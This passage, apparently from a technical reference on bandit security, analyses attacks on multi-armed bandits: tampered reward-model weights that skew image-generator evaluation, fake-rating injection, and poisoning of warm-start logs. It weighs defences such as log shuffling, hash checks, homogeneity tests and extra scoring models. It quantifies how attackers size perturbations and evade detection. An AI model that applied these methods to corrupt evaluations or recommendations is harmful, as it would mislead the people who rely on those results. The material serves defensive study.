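Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023) apply the same principle without tangent features in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. They assume only that the learner knows a set of functions that contains the uncorrupted reward function. A context is uncertain if two functions in this set can agree closely on past data but differ on the new context. The learner gives observations from uncertain contexts less weight when it fits its predictions. Their definition of corruption also includes modelling errors, so the guarantee covers a reward function that lies slightly outside the set.

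If the learner knows the total corruption, here written C as before, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\,D\,\log N} + C\,D,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where N measures the size of the function set. D is its eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of contexts in which agreement on the earlier ones never guarantees agreement on the next. For linear rewards, D is proportional to the number of features. The corruption term doesn't contain √T, and the example with a million rounds doesn't contradict this, because a learner that knows C can explore more to compensate.

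D can be very large for a large neural network. A network that can fit any rewards at 10,000 different contexts has an eluder dimension of at least 10,000, so over 10,000 rounds the bound would exceed the worst possible regret. Qi and colleagues' effective dimension avoids this by giving little weight to directions in which the tangent features hardly vary. But their analysis holds only for networks whose width grows as a power of T, which is far wider than the 200 units in their experiments.

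## What limits the attacker, and which defences help

The weight attack requires the reward model's weights, the logged samples in the order the learner will read them, the exact bandit rule, and a victim who loads the altered file. Anyone can download a public reward model, so an evaluator can do little about the first requirement but has some control over the other three.

The attacker has to know the exact rule because there are several versions of UCB. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, for example, use a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. For σ = 1, this is 2.1 times the bonus that Hosseini and colleagues use. Take the earlier avoidance attack with three arms, 100 rounds and 1,000 features. It works mainly by lowering the score of the best arm's first image by about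 3.5. Under the smaller bonus, this keeps the best arm out for the whole run. Under the larger one, the learner would return to that arm after about 12 rounds and read a second image, whose score the attack has hardly changed. Explore-then-commit would average five images, so the altered score would lower the best arm's average by only 0.7, less than its lead of 1. (These figures, like the other worked examples in this section, are this reference's own.)

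Evaluators can also avoid predictable random seeds, such as the 1 to 100 in the image test. Drawing the seeds at random after downloading the reward model takes no extra effort and keeps an attacker from regenerating the images, as long as the attacker can't read the stored ones.

### Shuffling the log

Hosseini and colleagues propose a simple defence, in which the evaluator randomly shuffles part of the logged data before the run. They tested shuffling the first T/4, T/2 and 3T/4 samples, where T is the horizon. Shuffling T/4 significantly reduced the success of all versions of the attack on a linear reward model, and shuffling 3T/4 reduced it further. They considered T/2 enough to mitigate the attack significantly. They show the success rates only in charts, and their appendix text lists T/2 where a chart's caption has T/4. The success rate was about 25% in their test without any attack,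 so even a perfect defence would not bring it to zero.

Shuffling works because the attack's inequalities compare running averages, such as the average of an arm's first three images. Reordering the images changes these averages, but not the average over the whole shuffled part. In the avoidance attack above, nearly all the damage comes from one image, which the learner has to read first. After a shuffle, the learner probably reads a different image first and pulls the best arm again. By the time it reaches the altered image, it has averaged many normal scores.

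| Part shuffled (100 rounds) | Chance that the altered image still comes first | Its average position | Drop in the arm's average at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/4, or 25 images per arm | 4% | 13 | 0.27 |
| T/2, or 50 images per arm | 2% | 25.5 | 0.14 |
| 3T/4, or 75 images per arm | 1.3% | 38 | 0.09 |

This may explain why shuffling more of the log helped more. The shuffled part also has to be larger than the part the learner reads. If explore-then-commit reads five images per arm and the evaluator shuffles only those five, their averages don't change, so the attack still works. If the evaluator shuffles 50 images per arm, an average of only 0.5 of the original five remain among the first five.

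An attacker who expects a shuffle can target each arm's average over the whole log, which reordering does not change. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. By the earlier estimate for a single comparison, with 1,000 features and 100 stored images per arm, a δ of norm 0.21 would bring a rival level with the best arm, and one of norm 0.43 would put it ahead by 1. The larger δ raises the score of each of the rival's images by about 1 and lowers each of the best arm's by about 1, so the order hardly matters. Its norm is about four times the 0.11 that the avoidance attack needs without shuffling, but less than half the norm of the original weights.

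Scoring new images from the same generators is a stronger defence. On new images, the δ of norm 0.43 would narrow the best arm's lead only from 1 to about 0.82, because it mostly exploits sampling noise in the original images. To mislead the bandit whichever images are scored, the attacker needs a norm of at least 0.71, as calculated earlier for the true gap. Generating new images costs money, but an evaluator could do it only for the two leading generators.

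Both defences are weaker when the attack relies on a true difference between the generators. In the earlier example with embeddings of length 1, an attack calculated from 50 images per arm would keep at least 69% of its effect on new images. Hosseini and colleagues don't report a shuffling test on their two image scorers, whose embeddings may behave more like this example than the synthetic data do.

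An evaluator can shuffle the log using a random seed chosen after the reward model is fixed, and there is no obvious reason to shuffle only part of it. Repeating the run with, say, 20 different orders takes little extra compute, because the evaluator can reuse the scores. If the winner keeps changing, a single run's result deserves little trust.

### Why corruption-robust algorithms gave little protection

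Some bandit algorithms can tolerate a limited number of false rewards. Hosseini and colleagues attacked two of them, each with 1,000 features and three or five arms.

| Algorithm | Rounds | Robustness setting | Norm of δ | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Slow | 1,000 | Corruption parameter of 0.5 | About 0.3 | 100% |
| ε-contamination UCB | 100 and 1,000 | 15% contamination, 10% trimming | About 0.2 | 100% |

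Fast-Slow, which Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced in 2018, gradually eliminates inferior arms. It widens the margin of error around each arm's average so that a few false rewards can't eliminate a good arm. Its regret still grows in proportion to the total corruption. The second algorithm, by Niss and Tewari (2020), is a version of UCB designed for an attacker who contaminates only a fraction ε of the rewards. Hosseini and colleagues used its trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme rewards.

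Both algorithms need enough unaltered rewards to outweigh the false ones. Suppose an arm has ten rewards of 1 and an attacker lowers one of them to −9. The ordinary average falls to 0, but an average that leaves out the highest and lowest rewards stays at 1. If the attacker instead lowers all ten rewards by 1, both averages fall to 0. An attacker can do this by altering the model's weights, because the same model scores every image. The false rewards are then consistent with each other, and no unaltered ones remain to offset them.

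The norm in the Fast-Slow test fits this explanation. If the algorithm pulls all the arms equally often until it can eliminate one, each arm gets up to about 333 pulls with three arms and 200 with five. Closing the gap over that many images would take a δ of norm 0.35 or 0.29, close to the reported 0.3. This suggests that the attack made small changes to most of the scores.

Trimming can also fail because the learner has too few rewards. With fewer than ten rewards, ten percent is less than one reward, so there may be nothing to trim. An attack that stops the learner from returning to the best arm keeps the number of rewards from that arm too low for trimming. Giving less weight to uncertain observations, as R-NeuralUCB does, would not solve the problem either, because the familiar observations come from the same tampered model.

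### Fake records and bounded rewards

An attacker without access to the weights can manipulate the feedback. Even algorithms designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily from round to round are vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) showed that an attacker can mislead any such algorithm with sublinear regret, while the total change to the rewards also grows sublinearly with the number of rounds. The attacker only needs to know how fast the regret grows.

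Many of the reward attacks discussed earlier can require rewards far outside the normal range, which a real system would reject. Limiting the range prevents those attacks but not all others. On the Yahoo data, for example, Ma and colleagues calculated altered rewards between 0 and 1, then rounded each to 0 or 1, so every altered record looked like an ordinary click or non-click.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 would not stop the weight attack either, because an attacker can stay within that range if they accept about five pulls of the best arm in 100 rounds.

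Zeng, He and colleagues also consider an attacker who can't change genuine feedback. Their example is a restaurant app, where an attacker can register fake users but can't rewrite real customers' ratings. Each fake record names an arm and gives it a reward within the valid range. The attacker waits until the learner has pulled a non-target arm a certain number of times, then adds enough of the lowest possible ratings to push its average below a threshold. The threshold lies safely below the target's average. If the arm has N records with average m, the threshold is ℓ and the lowest rating is $r_{\min}$, the number of fake records needed is

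$$\frac{m-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}}\,N.$$

In the experiment with a million rounds, N is 346. For an arm with an average of 0.7, a threshold of 0.2 and a lowest rating of 0, the attacker needs 865 fake records. These lower the arm's average to 0.2 and shrink its exploration bonus, because the learner counts them as real pulls. Even after a million rounds, the bonus is only about 0.16. The arm's UCB score is then about 0.36, which is below the target's average, since that average must be above 0.5 for the threshold to be 0.2. The learner therefore never returns to the arm.

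Zeng and colleagues tested this on ten films from MovieLens, with the least popular film as the target. After a million rounds, counting genuine and fake records, the target made up 99.68% of selections. The result was the same when the attacker was limited to batches of ten fake records per film, with waiting periods between batches. An attacker who used the same fake records at random times achieved only 0.02%, probably because the learner had collected many more genuine ratings by then.

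Zeng and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover this experiment. It requires the target's average reward to exceed the lowest possible reward by a margin that depends on the noise and the number of arms. With the experiment's settings, that margin is about 5.7, but the ratings are only 0 or 1. They note that a weaker condition at the moment of injection is enough in practice, and the experiment must depend on it.

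The learner in these tests had no defence. Based on the analysis, a possible defence is to keep collecting genuine feedback on arms that the learner has stopped choosing, which would dilute the fake records. If this feedback arrives at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake records at a steady rate too. Suppose a system picks films at random in 2% of the million rounds. Each of the ten films then gets about 2,000 extra genuine ratings, and the average in the example rises from 0.2 to about 0.51. But the system then keeps recommending some poor films even when nobody attacks it, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

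### Poisoning the log before deployment

In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can add fake records only to the log of past feedback that the learner starts with, known as a warm start. Everything the learner collects afterwards is genuine. The attacker wants UCB to choose the target in every later round.

This attack needs many fake records if the target's true average is close to the lowest possible reward. Favourable fake records raise the target's average, but each genuine rating pulls it down again. To keep the average a small amount ρ above the minimum for T rounds, the attacker needs a number of favourable records roughly proportional to Tρ. The attacker also needs a number of unfavourable records proportional to 1/ρ² to keep the competitors' UCB scores below the target's. The total is smallest when ρ makes the first number twice the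 second, so about two thirds of the fake records promote the target. Zeng and colleagues prove that any attack using close to the minimum number of fake records must divide them this way.

The total number of fake ratings grows like $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$, which is sublinear but still large. In one experiment with ten films and a million rounds, only 11 of the target's 669 ratings were positive. The attacker needs about 90,000 perfect ratings for the target and about 4,000 bad ones for each of the nine competitors, or roughly 126,000 in total, according to the paper's formulas. The genuine log contained only five ratings per film, so more than 99.9% of the poisoned log would be fake, and a simple count of the records would reveal the attack.

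For a target further from the minimum, the size of the attack can fall to the order of K log T, but the attacker needs data to know that the smaller attack is safe. With five genuine ratings per film, the attacker can't rule out that the target's true average is zero, so the construction always uses the larger attack. If the target's average in the clean log were 0.5, the attacker would need about 130 genuine ratings of it before starting to reduce the attack's size.

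Zeng and colleagues assume that the learner treats every record in the log as genuine. They suggest discounting, filtering or auditing old records as possible defences but don't test them. Their estimates of how much manipulation an attack requires also assume that the log contains few genuine records. More genuine records would make the averages harder to shift but would reduce the exploration bonuses that the attacker has to overcome, so the overall effect is unclear.

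### Detecting altered rewards

Most reward attacks leave traces, because they start lowering an arm's rewards partway through the run. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, use a homogeneity test to detect this. After each pull, the learner calculates a range around the arm's running average that should contain its true average. The range after n pulls extends to either side by

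$$\beta(n) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(2\log n + \log\frac{\pi^2 K}{3p}\right)},$$

where K is the number of arms and p is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole run. If no single value lies in all of an arm's ranges, the learner raises an alarm.

With ten arms, noise of 0.1 and a false-alarm limit of 5%, β is 0.36 after one pull and 0.056 after 100. Suppose an arm's first reward is 0.9 and its average has dropped to 0.4 by the 100th pull. The range after the first pull is 0.54 to 1.26, and the range after the 100th is about 0.34 to 0.46. These ranges don't overlap, so the test detects the attack. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected the attack by Jun and colleagues with high probability.

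An attacker who knows about the test can evade it by lowering an arm's rewards by the same amount from the first pull, so that the arm seems always to have been worse. The first arm pulled is harder to manipulate, because Wang and colleagues' attacker leaves its first reward unchanged and can lower later ones only as far as the test allows. Against UCB and epsilon-greedy, this stealthy attack fails with high probability if that first reward exceeds the target arm's true average by more than β(1), or 0.36 in the example. If the difference is smaller, the attack usually succeeds. A learner could therefore gain some protection by starting with the arm it expects to be best. This doesn't help every learner, since Wang and colleagues constructed randomised algorithms that a stealthy attack almost always defeats.

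The same test should detect the warm-start attack on the unpopular film. The attack supplies about 90,000 fake perfect ratings, but almost every genuine rating that follows is zero, so the film's average starts to fall. With that experiment's settings, the test would raise an alarm within about 2,400 online rounds. None of these papers tried the test against this attack.

The test is poorly suited to the weight attack. The tampered model scores images from the first round, so there is no change partway through the run. In the avoidance attack, the learner has only one score for the best arm and no other score to compare it with. An evaluator can get around this by scoring images the bandit never read.

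### Checking the weights and scores

The most direct defence against altered weights is to compare the downloaded file with a trusted original. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, makes this easy. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check detects small perturbations as reliably as large ones, for any bandit rule and any log. Hosseini and colleagues don't evaluate hashes, signatures or the other checks below, so these assessments are based on how the methods work, not on bandit experiments.

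The hash has to come from a source that the attacker doesn't control. If an attacker uploads a tampered model and publishes its hash on the same page, the two will match. A digital signature confirms that the holder of a particular key approved the file. It doesn't protect against a dishonest key owner, which is a risk if, for example, the company that published the reward model also makes one of the competing generators. The evaluator should also check the file each time the program loads it, since someone could alter it after the download.

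Harmless changes also alter a hash, such as converting a model to a lower numerical precision, which many people do to save memory. A trusted copy is more useful here, because the evaluator can compare the weights one by one. Conversion to the common 16-bit format changes a typical weight by at most 0.05%, while an attack of norm 0.11 in the example with 1,000 features changes a typical weight by about 11%, more than 200 times as much.

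Without a trusted copy, the evaluator can compare the scores of the images the bandit read with those of other images from the same generator. In the avoidance example, the best arm's first image would score about 3.5 standard deviations below the rest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about one in 4,000 falls that far below the average by chance. The evaluator needs new images if the attacker targets the whole log. In the earlier example, the rival would lead by 1 on the log, but the best arm would lead by 0.82 on new images. With 100 new images per arm, a discrepancy this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

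This comparison fails if the attacker uses a real difference between the generators, because new images then get altered scores too. A second scoring model from another source may reveal such an attack, because the altered weights affect only one of the two models. Disagreement between them is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering, since unaltered models can also disagree. For example, an attractive image that ignores half its prompt may score well with the aesthetic predictor and badly with ImageReward.

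Averaging two models' scores would make an attack harder but would not prevent it. If both models favour the best arm by the same amount, an attacker who controls one of them has to shift its scores twice as far as without averaging. Taking the median of three models' scores on a common scale limits the attacker more firmly, because if only one model is tampered with, the median for every image stays within the range of the other two scores. The attacker can still gain an advantage where the other two models disagree, and the evaluator has to score every image three times.

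### Defences for each access point

Rewards in transit need different protection from files. Jun and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter rewards when the system matches them to arms or sends the data to the module that updates the learner. Authenticating these messages would reveal changes made in transit, but it can't identify a fake user who submits ratings through the normal channel. In linear bandits, a target's features can also make it impractical to promote, but the evaluator can't rely on this.

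| Access point | Defence | Evidence | What the defence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Compare the file's hash, signature or weights with a trusted original | Reasoned | A dishonest publisher, or changes after the check |
| Model weights | Shuffle the log | Tested by Hosseini and colleagues, with partial success | Attacks on averages over the whole log |
| Model weights | Compare scores on logged and new images | Reasoned | Attacks that use true differences between generators |
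| Model weights | Add a second or third scoring model | Reasoned | Cases where honest models disagree |
| Model weights | Use a corruption-robust bandit | Tested by Hosseini and colleagues, without success | The attack succeeded in every reported setting |
| Rewards in transit | Authenticate messages between system components | Reasoned | Fake users and compromised components |
| Rewards in transit | Run the homogeneity test | Proved and simulated by Wang and colleagues | Constant changes that start with an arm's first pull |
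| Contexts before a choice | Authenticate the contexts or recalculate them from the source data | Reasoned | False data at the source |
| Contexts before a choice | Use a robust learner such as R-NeuralUCB | Tested, with partial success | About half of the attacked rounds |
| Logged data, if the attacker can alter or add records | Store a hash of the log, and audit new records | Reasoned | Records that were false when they entered the log |
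| Logged data, if the attacker can add records | Keep collecting genuine feedback on every arm | Suggested by the analysis of Zeng and colleagues, but not tested | Attackers who can keep adding records; regret also rises without an attack |
| Logged data, if the attacker can only read them | Keep the seeds and images private, and choose the order after fixing the reward model | Shuffling tested, privacy reasoned | Attacks based on the attacker's own images from the same generators |
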